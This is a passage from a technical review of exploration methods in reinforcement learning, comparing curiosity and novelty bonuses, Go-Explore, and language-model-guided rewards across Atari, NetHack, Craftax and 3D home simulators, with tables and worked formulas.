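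Burda and colleagues built the maze with a television for the same study because they hadn't seen randomness trap agents in their game experiments. The television slowed learning with both random features and inverse-dynamics features, which offer little protection when the agent itself changes the channel.

### Why curiosity often matches the score

When a player dies in an Atari game, the game usually returns to a screen the player has seen many times. A curious agent earns little intrinsic reward there because it can already predict what happens. It therefore learns to stay alive, which in many games also earns points. *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (2021) reports the same effect with a different novelty bonus, which typically fell sharply when the agent died and returned to something familiar.

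Game designers also tend to reward progress with new things to see. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. An agent rewarded only for surprise therefore has an incentive to keep hitting bricks. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at arranging environments so that curiosity guides people through them.

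In Pong, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it learned to keep the ball in play rather than to win. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator. A household robot with the same reward might become skilled at handling cups without ever putting one in the sink.

### The re-test

By 2019, papers on exploration were reporting much higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested four exploration bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. They trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions and five runs per game. The bonuses were pseudo-counts from the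 original density model (CTS), pseudo-counts from a neural density model (PixelCNN), random network distillation and ICM. The baseline had no bonus and explored by taking a random action 1 percent of the time for most of training.

On Montezuma's Revenge, distillation and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, well above the baseline, while ICM scored only slightly above it. The newer bonuses were no better than the 2016 one. The table gives the scores after 50 million frames on this game and five others with sparse rewards.

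| Game | Random actions | CTS | PixelCNN | Distillation | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 954 | 991 | 951 |
| Pitfall! | −4 | −14 | −10 | −4 | −13 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 680 | 320 | 12,156 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 1,921 | 1,444 | 2,347 | 2,076 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible overall advantage for the bonuses on the hard games other than Montezuma's Revenge, although ICM's score on Private Eye stands out. The baseline beat every bonus on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, each bonus improved a few scores and lowered others by about as much. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than the baseline on games that are easy to explore.

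One possible reason was that the researchers had tuned each bonus, including its weight, for Montezuma's Revenge. They therefore retuned CTS and distillation on five other games, but the overall result stayed the same. Longer training didn't help much either. When agents trained for a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and only distillation kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

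Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms had made the bonuses partly redundant. Rainbow stores its experiences and replays the most informative ones more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare success without a bonus for repeating it. Researchers had classified some of these games as hard because an older agent failed at them.

The re-test is strong evidence about the bonus formulas, since the games and the learning algorithm stayed the same, but weaker evidence about complete systems. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other techniques that were critical to distillation's original score. Burda and colleagues had also used about ten times as many frames as the re-test. In their set-up, distillation clearly beat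 the same system without a bonus on three games, and the re-test doesn't overturn that result.

The gains fail to carry over with PPO, the algorithm that Burda and colleagues used, as well as with Rainbow. *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports a PPO comparison on 20 Atari games, in which distillation helped a great deal on hard games such as Venture but sharply reduced scores in a range of others.

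A bonus can raise a score for reasons other than novelty. In *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020), agents received intrinsic rewards at random, regardless of what they had seen, and did considerably better than the baseline in several Atari games. A study that compares a novelty bonus only with no bonus therefore can't rule out that some of the benefit comes from disrupting the agent's behaviour.

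### Getting back to the frontier

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues offered a different explanation for why bonuses stall. In *Go-Explore* (2019) and its successor, *First return, then explore* (2020), they argue that agents often find promising places but then fail to use them, for two reasons.

*Detachment* means losing track of places worth exploring further. Suppose the household robot starts between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, using up the novelty bonus there, and then happens to try the right one. By the time it has finished with the right corridor, its network may have lost the behavior that took it to the middle of the left one. The far half is still new, but the robot gets almost no bonus on the way there, so little guides it back.

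*Derailment* means that the agent's own exploration stops it from getting back to a promising place. An agent that acts randomly 1 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of making the 70 decisions to Montezuma's first key without a random action. In Private Eye, Lintunen and Machado count about 600 decisions from the start to an important item, a gun, which lowers the chance to about 0.2 percent. Many random actions do no harm, but a single one can be fatal at the edge of a pit. Longer routes therefore make derailment worse even if the environment has no more states.

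Go-Explore separates returning to a state from exploring beyond it. It keeps an archive of interestingly different states and how to reach them. It picks one, returns to it without random actions, explores from there, and adds what it finds to the archive. In a simulator, it can return by reloading a saved state. *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a second phase that makes the solution robust to small disturbances.

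Ali Taïga and colleagues cite a score of 400,000 for Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, about 50 times the average for random network distillation. A gain this large supports the diagnosis, but the comparison isn't controlled. Go-Explore could reload saved game states, which a household robot can't do, and its highest scores also relied on information that people had chosen for this game, such as which room the character was in.

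Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, addressed the problem without reloading. It combined a distillation bonus with a memory of the current episode, so visiting the same place could earn a bonus again in the next episode. It also learned a range of policies, from very exploratory ones to ones that maximized only the score, and learned which to use at each stage of training. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, but it needed tens of billions of frames.

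### Fixed games with progress built in

The Atari games are a useful test because their designers wanted to entertain people and didn't build them for a particular learning algorithm. However, entertaining people meant designing the games to suit human curiosity. In Montezuma's Revenge, new rooms contain the keys, treasure and doors that the player needs, so an agent that looks for new rooms will usually also find points. Success in such a game is weak evidence that the agent will do well where most new things are irrelevant, as in the room full of lamps.

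The rooms also stay the same in every attempt, so an agent can use up the novelty of one and move on to the next. Comparing games can't isolate the effect of size, because games of different sizes also differ in too many other ways.

Agents still progress slowly when they can't reload the game or train on very large amounts of experience. Lintunen and Machado tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten especially hard Atari games, with 200 million frames each. As it plays, Wayfarer learns features of the screen that change slowly, and practises skills that raise or lower those features. It averaged 0.54 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. A version without the skills did worse in a shorter test, so the skills appear to help. In Pitfall!, one skill took the character across a deadly puddle and another got it over holes in the ground, both within the first fifth of training,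 but the agent never scored above zero.

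## Open-ended game worlds and realistic 3D scenes

Some newer test worlds differ from Montezuma's Revenge in that each attempt has a new map and a successful run takes tens of thousands of steps. In 2024, researchers added intrinsic rewards to the task reward in Craftax, one of these worlds, but none improved the score. The game's size may be the reason, but the task reward may also have been frequent enough to make a bonus unnecessary. In realistic 3D homes, an agent with no task reward explored well once it had a lasting memory of what it had seen.

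### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 with simple graphics. The player has to descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet and escape. A win can take a human player more than 50,000 steps, according to *Syllabus* (2024). *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) adds that people often need years to win for the first time, even with a wiki.

In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned NetHack into a test for reinforcement learning. They trained agents with a standard deep learning method and random network distillation, and reported success in the game's early stages. Four years later, *Syllabus* reported that agents that learn by playing still performed worse than hand-written programs and agents that imitate recorded games.

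Poor results in NetHack are hard to attribute to the game's size. NetHack has a huge number of states and very long attempts, but it also hides most of the map, and many events, such as the outcome of a fight, are random. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) mentions hundreds of entities that behave in different ways. Players also rely on common sense and knowledge of mythology. *MiniHack the Planet* therefore offers a kit for building smaller tasks from NetHack's parts, so researchers can study one difficulty at a time.

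### One billion steps in Craftax

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, built a game that is easier than NetHack and runs much faster. They started with Crafter, the survival game that people and agents played in the study by Lidayan and colleagues, and rewrote it as Craftax-Classic. A standard PPO agent with no intrinsic reward nearly solved this version, averaging 90 percent of the maximum reward after a billion steps. They then created the full Craftax, which is much larger:

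| | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Floors | 1 | 9 |
| Achievements | 22 | 65 |
| Kinds of creature | 3 | 19 |
| Available actions | 17 | 43 |

The game generates every floor anew for each attempt, and the player sees only the 99 squares around the character. The effect of each potion colour also changes, so the player has to learn it again each time. One of the researchers, who knew the rules well, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run.

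In each attempt, the agent earns a reward the first time it completes an achievement. In early experiments every achievement was worth 1, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died soon after entering. Matthews and colleagues therefore raised the reward for harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8, which brought the maximum total to 226. Agents also lose 0.1 for each point of damage and gain 0.1 for each point of health they recover.

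The main experiment compared PPO, PPO with a memory network, and PPO with one of three intrinsic rewards: random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and E3B. Each agent trained for a billion steps with ten random seeds. A person playing at five steps per second would take more than six years to play that many steps.

None of the intrinsic rewards raised the score, and E3B lowered it significantly. Memory helped, mainly because the agent with memory entered the first dungeon more often. No agent made appreciable progress on the second floor below the surface or on the two hardest groups of achievements. Extending the training of the agent with memory to ten billion steps barely improved its score.

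The comparison may have slightly favoured agents without a bonus, because Matthews and colleagues tuned the general settings for plain PPO, with one run per setting, and reused them for the other agents. But a small disadvantage is unlikely to explain why three different bonuses all failed to help.

### How E3B works

E3B stands for Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses. It rewards observations that differ from what the agent has already seen in the current attempt. An encoder φ turns each observation o into a list of features, and the bonus at step t is

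b = φ(o_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o_t)

The matrix C summarises the features of all earlier observations in the attempt:

C = λI + Σ φ(o_i) φ(o_i)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier steps i, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes C invertible at the start.

Suppose the encoder describes grass as (1, 0) and a cave as (0, 1), and λ is 1. At the start, seeing either one earns a bonus of 1. After nine views of grass, C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so another view of grass earns 1/10, but a first view of the cave still earns 1. Geometrically, the earlier observations form an ellipse that is long in familiar directions, and the agent earns more for observations outside it.

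In this example, the bonus for grass after N views is 1/(N + 1), much like a count bonus. But E3B also works when no two observations are identical, because similar observations have similar features. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) trains the encoder with an inverse model, as ICM does, so that the features describe what the agent can affect.

The matrix resets at the start of each attempt. This suits generated worlds, where knowing the agent's location on an earlier map is of little use on the current one. But it also means the bonus never runs out. An agent that has seen grass in a million attempts still earns a bonus for first seeing it in the next. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that E3B is not a form of potential-based shaping, so the best policy under the combined reward is not guaranteed to be the best policy for the task. This may be why E3B hurt performance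 in Craftax more than distillation and ICM did, since their rewards tend to fade as the agent gains experience.

E3B did change what the agent explored. It produced the best results on eating a plant, which Matthews and colleagues consider perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter. The agent with memory ignored this achievement but had a higher total score. An intrinsic reward can therefore lead an agent to a difficult achievement while distracting it from others that are worth more.

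### A frequent reward or a large world

Matthews and colleagues suggest that the bonuses failed to help because the task reward was already dense enough to learn from. Agents without a bonus quickly mastered most of the basic achievements. The grid-world experiments of Malegaonkar and colleagues support this idea, because E3B stopped helping once the task reward guided agents along the correct path.

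This explanation fits the start of the game better than the rest. The reward is dense on the surface, where an agent can complete many simple achievements, but sparse for an agent that needs to get past the first dungeon. If reward density were the whole explanation, the bonuses should have started to help there, but they did not.

The environment's size could explain this second failure. A complete run takes tens of thousands of steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.00004 of its value. A bonus that leads the agent a little farther each time may still leave it far from the next large reward.

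Survival is another possible obstacle. Exploration had already brought the agents to the first dungeon, which had valuable rewards. To go farther, they also had to fight well enough to stay alive, and curiosity about a new floor doesn't help an agent learn to fight if it dies almost immediately.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it used only one version of the large game and one task reward. A stricter test would make the reward sparser without changing the map, or remove floors without changing how often the agent earns a reward.

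### Random actions instead of novelty

A 2026 study repeated part of the Craftax comparison with a different purpose. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, wanted an agent to explore without any bonus. They reasoned that trying an uncertain action makes sense only if the agent will get another chance. Their objective, ReMax, therefore scores a policy by the best of M tries:

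J = E[max(value of try 1, …, value of try M)]

Suppose the agent must choose between two buttons. It believes that button B is the right one with probability 0.75 and button A with probability 0.25, and the right button is worth 1. With one try, it should always press B, for an expected value of 0.75. With two tries from the same policy, always pressing B still gives only 0.75, because a second press of B can't help if A is right. If the agent presses B with probability p, the expected value of the better try is

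0.75·[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25·[1 − p²]

This peaks at about 0.81 when p = 0.75. The agent therefore does best by pressing A a quarter of the time, even though it gets no reward for variety.

In a long game, the agent can't return to the same moment and try again, so the researchers' algorithm, RePPO, uses the agent's value estimates to calculate how much an action is likely to improve on the best of the other tries. The formula also works when the number of tries isn't a whole number, so the researchers can adjust the amount of exploration gradually.

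They trained each agent for a billion steps in the full Craftax, with five random seeds. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum. The *entropy bonus*, a common addition to PPO, rewards a policy for keeping its actions random.

| Agent | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31 | 11.66 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 9.62 | 11.68 |
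| PPO that estimates the value of each action | 9.31 | 11.85 |
| RePPO, 1.2 tries | 11.87 | not tested |
| RePPO, 1.4 tries | 10.79 | not tested |

With the entropy bonus, adding distillation raised the score by 0.02 percentage points, or about 0.05 of a point out of 226. Without the entropy bonus, the gain was 0.31 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs. These small gains support the earlier finding that novelty adds almost nothing in Craftax. The entropy bonus raised the score of plain PPO by 2.35 percentage points, which shows that some exploration does help.

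RePPO matched the best PPO agents without a bonus, but didn't clearly beat them. Nishimori and colleagues note that its behaviour looked more like random variation in single actions than a coherent search over many steps. No agent in the table reached an eighth of the maximum score, so getting deep into the game remained a problem.

### C-TeC and unpredictable futures

An agent without a task reward gives a cleaner test of an intrinsic reward, because the task reward can't do the same job. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, ran this test in Craftax-Classic. Their method, C-TeC, rewards an agent for situations whose later consequences are hard to predict. It works as follows:

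1. One encoder, φ, turns the current state and action into a list of numbers. Another, ψ, does the same for a later state.
2. Training brings the two lists closer together when the later state really followed from the current one, and pushes them apart when it came from somewhere else in the agent's experience.
3. The agent's reward is the distance between the lists for a later state that did follow:

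r_int = ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_later)‖

A large distance means that the encoders did not expect this future. If they learned perfectly, the average reward would equal

E[log p(s_later) − log p(s_later | s_t, a_t)]

apart from a constant. Here p(s_later) is how common the later state is in all of the agent's experience, and the other probability is how common it is after this particular state and action.

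Suppose a robot has spent equal time in four rooms, so each has a probability of 0.25. If it enters the bedroom and the door locks behind it, it will stay there with probability 1, so the reward is log 0.25 − log 1, or about −1.39. If it instead enters a hallway and then visits all four rooms equally often, the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0. The robot therefore prefers the hallway, because it can still reach all four rooms from there.

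Unlike a plain surprise reward, C-TeC tends to ignore random noise. If a television shows a new random picture at every step, the current picture doesn't help match present states to their futures, so training doesn't push the encoders to represent it. In a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent still visited every cell. A television that stayed on a random channel for several minutes might be harder to ignore, because the current channel would help predict the next few pictures.

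In Craftax-Classic, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than distillation, ICM, E3B or random play. The learning agents all used the same version of PPO and received no task reward. This is good evidence that the older rewards left room for improvement in a world of that size. Mohamed and colleagues suggest, from their experiments with simulated robots, that C-TeC may have an advantage because its reward doesn't fade to zero as the agent explores more of the environment, unlike the rewards from distillation and ICM.

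The result doesn't show that C-TeC would raise scores in the full Craftax. The smaller game has one floor, and ordinary PPO nearly solves it with the task reward. Mohamed and colleagues leave combining C-TeC with task rewards to future work. The "future" in C-TeC's formula was also little more than the next few moments in this game, because the setting they chose puts about 97 percent of the weight on the nearest three states.

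### Curiosity in photorealistic homes

In realistic 3D scenes, the same room looks different from every angle, a difficulty that top-down games mostly avoid. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes how curious agents in such scenes tend to get stuck in loops. In a standard method such as ICM, the prediction model learns between attempts but keeps no record of the current one. If it predicts a view badly, it will do so again when the agent comes back a minute later, so the agent can keep collecting reward from places it has already seen.

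The study replaced the usual prediction model with a 3D reconstruction of the scene that grows during each attempt. The reconstruction uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. After each move, the program draws what the agent should see from its new position and compares a blurred version of this drawing with a blurred version of the real image. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the agent earns 0.5. Otherwise it earns almost nothing. A wall the agent has already seen is in the reconstruction, so returning to it brings almost no reward.

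The agent also has its own memory, a transformer network that receives the images and actions from the attempt so far. It needs this memory to find its way to unexplored places. During training, the reconstruction uses depth measurements and the camera's exact position. Afterwards, the agent explores with camera images alone.

The researchers trained the agent in 800 scanned buildings for 110 million steps, with no task reward. It controlled a simulated drone that could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause. The table compares the agent with two versions of an earlier method that builds an explicit map, by how much of the reachable surface each had seen in 100 new buildings.

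| Agent | After 256 steps | After 512 steps | After 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity with lasting memory | 56.5% | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| Map-based, camera only | 47.7% | 58.3% | 68.9% |
| Map-based, camera and depth sensor | 52.7% | 64.9% | 74.6% |

The curious agent kept a clear lead over the map-based agent with the same kind of camera, but its lead over the agent with a depth sensor had almost disappeared by the end. The curious agent also learned to look for doorways and return to junctions, which requires passing through familiar areas where it earns no reward. To help it learn this, the researchers replaced some of its actions with random ones for part of the training.

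The experiments on memory tell us more about why curiosity fails. With ICM's usual prediction model, the agent spun in place or got stuck against objects, much like the ICM agent that kept turning in the six-room grid world. When the reconstruction kept only the last 64 images, the agent wandered only around its immediate surroundings. Limiting the agent's own memory also made it explore less.

The 64-image test is especially useful because the buildings, the agent and the type of reward stayed the same. Replacing ICM with the full reconstruction changed more than memory, since the reconstruction also received depth and position. The scenes contained no moving objects, so the study provides little evidence about noise. The researchers also measured exploration by how much of the building the agent saw, so no new view could count as irrelevant.

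Pretraining on curiosity also helped with later tasks. In one, the agent had to find apples placed around a building. An agent trained for 110 million steps on curiosity and then 8 million on the task reward found more apples than one trained on the task reward for all 118 million steps. Both agents had the same total experience, unlike in many tests of pretraining. The advantage was larger when the training scenes contained fewer apples.

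### Telling the causes apart

These experiments suggest five reasons why an intrinsic reward may help less in a large environment. An experimenter can test each one by changing a different part of the setup.

| Possible cause | What to change | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant novelty | How many new but useless things the world contains | In Craftax, E3B did best at eating plants but lowered the total score |
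| Sample cost | The amount of training | Ten times as much training barely helped a Craftax agent without a bonus |
| A degraded signal | The formula for the intrinsic reward | C-TeC beat three older rewards in Craftax-Classic |
| Forgetting | How much the agent or its prediction model remembers | With a 64-image memory, the 3D agent stayed close to where it was |
| A task reward that is already dense | How often the task gives a reward | Curiosity helped more when there were fewer apples |

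The evidence is most direct for a degraded signal and for forgetting, because researchers changed the reward formula or the memory while keeping the world the same. These two causes overlap in the 3D study, because when the reconstruction loses a room, the agent's reward for returning there no longer measures novelty. The six-room experiment also showed that changing the formula can turn failure into success in a world of the same size.

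The apple experiment is good evidence that the density of the task reward matters, since the buildings were the same size throughout. It supports Matthews and colleagues' explanation for Craftax but doesn't prove it, because finding an apple requires only movement, whereas getting deep into Craftax also requires tools and fighting.

Sample efficiency is harder to judge. The ten-billion-step run had no intrinsic reward, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would eventually have helped. In a separate test without a task reward, a simulated four-legged robot trained with C-TeC reached 1,916 distinct positions in a maze after 50 million steps and about 2,500 after 500 million. Ten times as much experience brought only about 30 percent more coverage, although the robot may have been running out of new places to visit.

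Irrelevant novelty has the weakest direct support here, though the argument for it is strong. The plant result fits the idea, but eating a plant earns a reward, so plants aren't strictly irrelevant. A direct test would add harmless new objects to Craftax and measure whether a bonus became less useful as their number grew.

Comparing scores between benchmarks can't replace such tests. PPO's score falls from 90 percent of the maximum in Craftax-Classic to about 12 percent in Craftax, but the larger game also has more dangerous creatures, more actions, potions with changing effects and different rewards. The drop occurs even without an intrinsic reward, so it measures how much harder the game is rather than how much less a bonus helps.

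Craftax is fast enough for a better experiment. Researchers could build versions with one, three and nine floors, make the task reward either frequent or rare in each, and train agents with and without a bonus. Ten seeds for each of the 12 combinations would require 120 runs. A billion-step run can finish in about an hour on one graphics card, so all 120 would take about five days on that card if the bonus didn't slow training much.

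## Experiments that add human knowledge to exploration

If exploration stalls in large environments because most of what is new there is irrelevant, agents should explore better once they have some indication of what matters. Since 2023, several research groups have tested this by adding human knowledge to the intrinsic reward, usually from a language model trained on human writing. The clearest support comes from the game Crafter, where agents unlocked about three times as many achievements when a novelty reward left out nonsensical goals. But people still had to connect the language model to each game, and the model's mistakes led to errors in the reward.

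### Goals suggested by a language model

Du and colleagues designed their method, Exploring with LLMs (ELLM), to keep agents away from irrelevant novelty by rewarding them for goals that a language model suggests. In Crafter it works as follows:

1. A program describes the scene in words, listing the visible objects, the object in front of the character and the contents of the inventory.
2. A language model receives this description and a list of verbs, and suggests goals such as chopping a tree.
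3. The agent acts, and another program describes what it did.
4. A text network turns this description and each suggestion into lists of numbers and compares them. The agent earns a reward if the best match is close enough.
5. The system drops any goal the agent has already achieved in that episode, so each goal earns a reward only once.

The comparison in step 4 uses cosine similarity. If c is the list of numbers for the agent's action and g is the list for a goal,

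similarity = (c · g) / (‖c‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine similarity between the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would receive a reward of 0.96 for this match, but would receive no reward for a similarity of 0.8.

Du and colleagues also changed the game, Crafter. It normally has a single "do" button that chops when the character faces a tree and drinks when it faces water, which builds in a lot of human knowledge. They replaced the button with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a tree. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed for a crafting table.

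Without any task reward, ELLM agents learned to unlock about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty, including those using random network distillation, unlocked fewer than three. An *oracle* agent, which received a hand-written reward for every sensible goal, unlocked about nine.

The most informative comparison is between the oracle and an agent called *Novelty*, neither of which used a language model. *Novelty* earned rewards for any goal that the verbs and nouns could express, including drinking a tree, as long as it faced the right object. For both agents, hand-written code checked the goals, and each goal could earn a reward only once per episode. The only intended difference was that the oracle's list left out the nonsensical goals, yet the oracle unlocked at least three times as many achievements. Both agents had the same maps, the same limited view and no task reward,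 so these factors can't explain the gap.

However, the researchers had added many of the nonsensical actions themselves. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant goals can ruin a novelty reward, but it doesn't show how much such goals contribute to failures in unmodified games.

Agents still needed to be rewarded for novelty as well as relevance. When Du and colleagues let ELLM agents earn a reward for the same goal repeatedly, the agents learned a small set of easy goals and kept repeating them.

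### From pretraining to later tasks

In Crafter, continuing to train the pretrained network on the task reward worked poorly for every method, including the oracle. Early in this fine-tuning, agents often unlearned useful behaviours, even basic ones such as walking up to objects. Du and colleagues suspect that this happened because rewards suddenly became much rarer, so the agent lowered its estimates of how much reward its usual actions would bring and stopped taking them.

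The researchers had more success when they trained a new network and used the old one only to guide exploration. Half of the actions the new agent would otherwise have taken at random came from the pretrained policy. They tested seven tasks, such as attacking a cow and placing two plants in a row, and ELLM was the only method with some success on all of them. Its best version had extra help from a list of subgoals for each task. Results also varied a lot between runs. During pretraining, ELLM agents had usually practised attacking cows but rarely made a wood sword, so success on the sword task depended on how soon each agent happened to find the solution.

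The oracle practised the right goals and still did badly after fine-tuning, so another agent's low score may reflect the method of transfer rather than its skills. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that skills learned without a task are useless.

Results were more mixed in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot moves misplaced objects to where surveyed crowd workers said they belong. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each a single room with five misplaced objects, and asked a language model whether each object belonged in each place. The model answered correctly for 88 to 94 percent of the wrong placements but only 50 to 88 percent of the right ones. Some of its apparent errors were reasonable, such as accepting a vase on the living-room table.

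ELLM did better than the novelty methods during pretraining in three of the four scenes. Its success rates were much higher in the two scenes where the language model identified correct placements most accurately. With further training, it matched or beat the other methods, but its advantage was smaller when the pretrained policy only guided exploration.

### Preferences in NetHack

Judging an event is often easier than proposing a goal. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used this idea in NetHack, where existing intrinsic rewards had barely improved the game score. The game often displays short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which it preferred. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r that matched the answers:

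P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If two messages score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that the language model will prefer the first 73 percent of the time. During play, the agent earns

r_int = r(message) / N(message)^β

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode and β controls how fast the reward fades. With β = 1, a message with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 the first time and 0.3 the third time. Messages below a minimum score earn nothing. Like ELLM, Motif therefore combines relevance with novelty within an episode.

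An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards worked better still. Three other tasks gave a reward only for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained with random network distillation had the highest final success rate on the second-level task, but they never reached the third or fourth level in the two harder tasks, where Motif agents made substantial progress.

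This pattern fits the idea that novelty is enough for a short search and relevance matters more in a long one. All three tasks used the same game, but deeper levels also contain more dangerous monsters, so distance wasn't the only difference.

Motif also changed how soon the agent received feedback. A reward for opening a door comes before the agent has found anything behind it. Klissarov and colleagues compare this early reward to a value function, which estimates future reward. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of relevance from the benefit of earlier feedback. The messages came from agents that had trained on the game score for up to a billion steps, so the language model was ranking events that those agents had already reached.

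### Filtering out boring tasks

A reward for learning progress can steer an agent away from noise, but not from things that are learnable but useless. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could filter these out. They used a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies, gave the agent one task at a time and rewarded it for completing the task. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 that the agent always failed.

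The system chose tasks mainly by how fast the agent's success rate on them was changing. It then used GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplied the weights of the others by 0.001. Of the 105 achievable tasks, 15 were interesting. If learning progress were the same on all 105, the agent would spend 15/105, or about 14 percent, of its practice on interesting tasks without the filter. With a perfect filter, the share would be 15/(15 + 90 × 0.001), or more than 99 percent.

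The table shows how many tasks agents learned in 100 million steps, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. The numbers are medians over ten runs.

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the language model's judgement | 14 | 82 |

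The experiment separates two problems with having many goals: some tasks are impossible, and others are boring. Learning progress dealt with the impossible tasks, and filtering with the language model prevented most of the harm from the boring ones. A hand-built judge did about as well as the language model. Agents with the filter also learned more of the boring tasks, perhaps because an agent that is good at collecting wood can usually collect three pieces.

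This is the closest test so far of the claim that learnable but irrelevant goals hold agents back, because it changed the system for choosing goals and kept the world the same. But the boring tasks were mostly repetitions of the interesting ones, which makes them easy to recognise. The filter also worked when the interesting tasks were combined or replaced with synonyms. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of task, agents learned one task with random choice, four with learning progress and eight with the filter. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but even the best agents learned less than 1 percent of the tasks.

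Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 invent tasks for a simulated kitchen and write the code that checked them. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also generates code for the environments and compares each new task with similar earlier ones to decide whether it is interesting.

### Skills as programs

An agent may know that a diamond is worth having without knowing how to get one. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) therefore has a language model write each skill as a short program with a success test and a list of prerequisites. The program for a stone pickaxe, for example, checks whether the character has wood and stone and is near a crafting table. If the character has no stone, the program passes control to the skill for mining stone, which may in turn pass control to the skill for making a wood pickaxe. At every step, the agent receives the first skill in the chain that it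 can attempt now, and earns a reward for completing it.

The language model sees the game's source code, without any mention of the official achievements. A second model call rejects faulty or repetitive proposals. The system then trains a copy of the agent with each new skill, and keeps the skill only if its success rate rises by at least five percentage points. The language model also revises existing skills, for instance by adding a forgotten prerequisite. The system doesn't use the language model while the agent acts. ELLM does, and a run of five million steps would need 27 hours of queries if the researchers didn't store and reuse the answers.

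The table gives median success rates on human-defined achievements, with averages in brackets. XLand-MiniGrid is a set of grid worlds where the rules for combining objects change every episode, and AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D home simulator.

| World | ELLM | OMNI | CODE-SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 8.1% (39.8%) | 15.8% (39.2%) | 94.8% (67.2%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid | 29.7% (45.4%) | 2.2% (19.3%) | 79.2% (61.6%) |
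| AI2-THOR | 0% (22.0%) | 0% (20.1%) | 66.7% (56.1%) |

The averages measure the gap more fairly than the medians, because an agent that masters slightly less than half of the achievements and fails at the rest has a median near zero. In Craftax-Classic, ELLM used stored suggestions from its original experiments, while CODE-SHARP used a much newer language model, so some of CODE-SHARP's lead may come from the model.

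Another test shows that the prerequisites mattered. Bornemann and colleagues replaced each program with one that listed the whole chain of steps in a fixed order, but kept the skill's name and test for success. They used both kinds of program to direct the same trained agent. In Craftax-Classic, the median success rate fell from 94.8 to 38.9 percent with the fixed lists. These lists couldn't adapt to the current situation, and the language model made more errors when writing them. Both versions had equally relevant goals, so relevance alone doesn't explain CODE-SHARP's success.

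CODE-SHARP also worked in the full Craftax, where three intrinsic rewards had failed to raise the score. Over two billion steps, it produced about 90 skills on average and trained an agent on them without the game's own rewards. A language model then wrote plans that called these skills to solve four groups of difficult tasks. The agent scored 50.5, compared with 47.9 for an agent pretrained on the game's rewards and then fine-tuned on each group. CODE-SHARP's agent did better at crafting and in the first dungeon but worse at navigation and in the mines.

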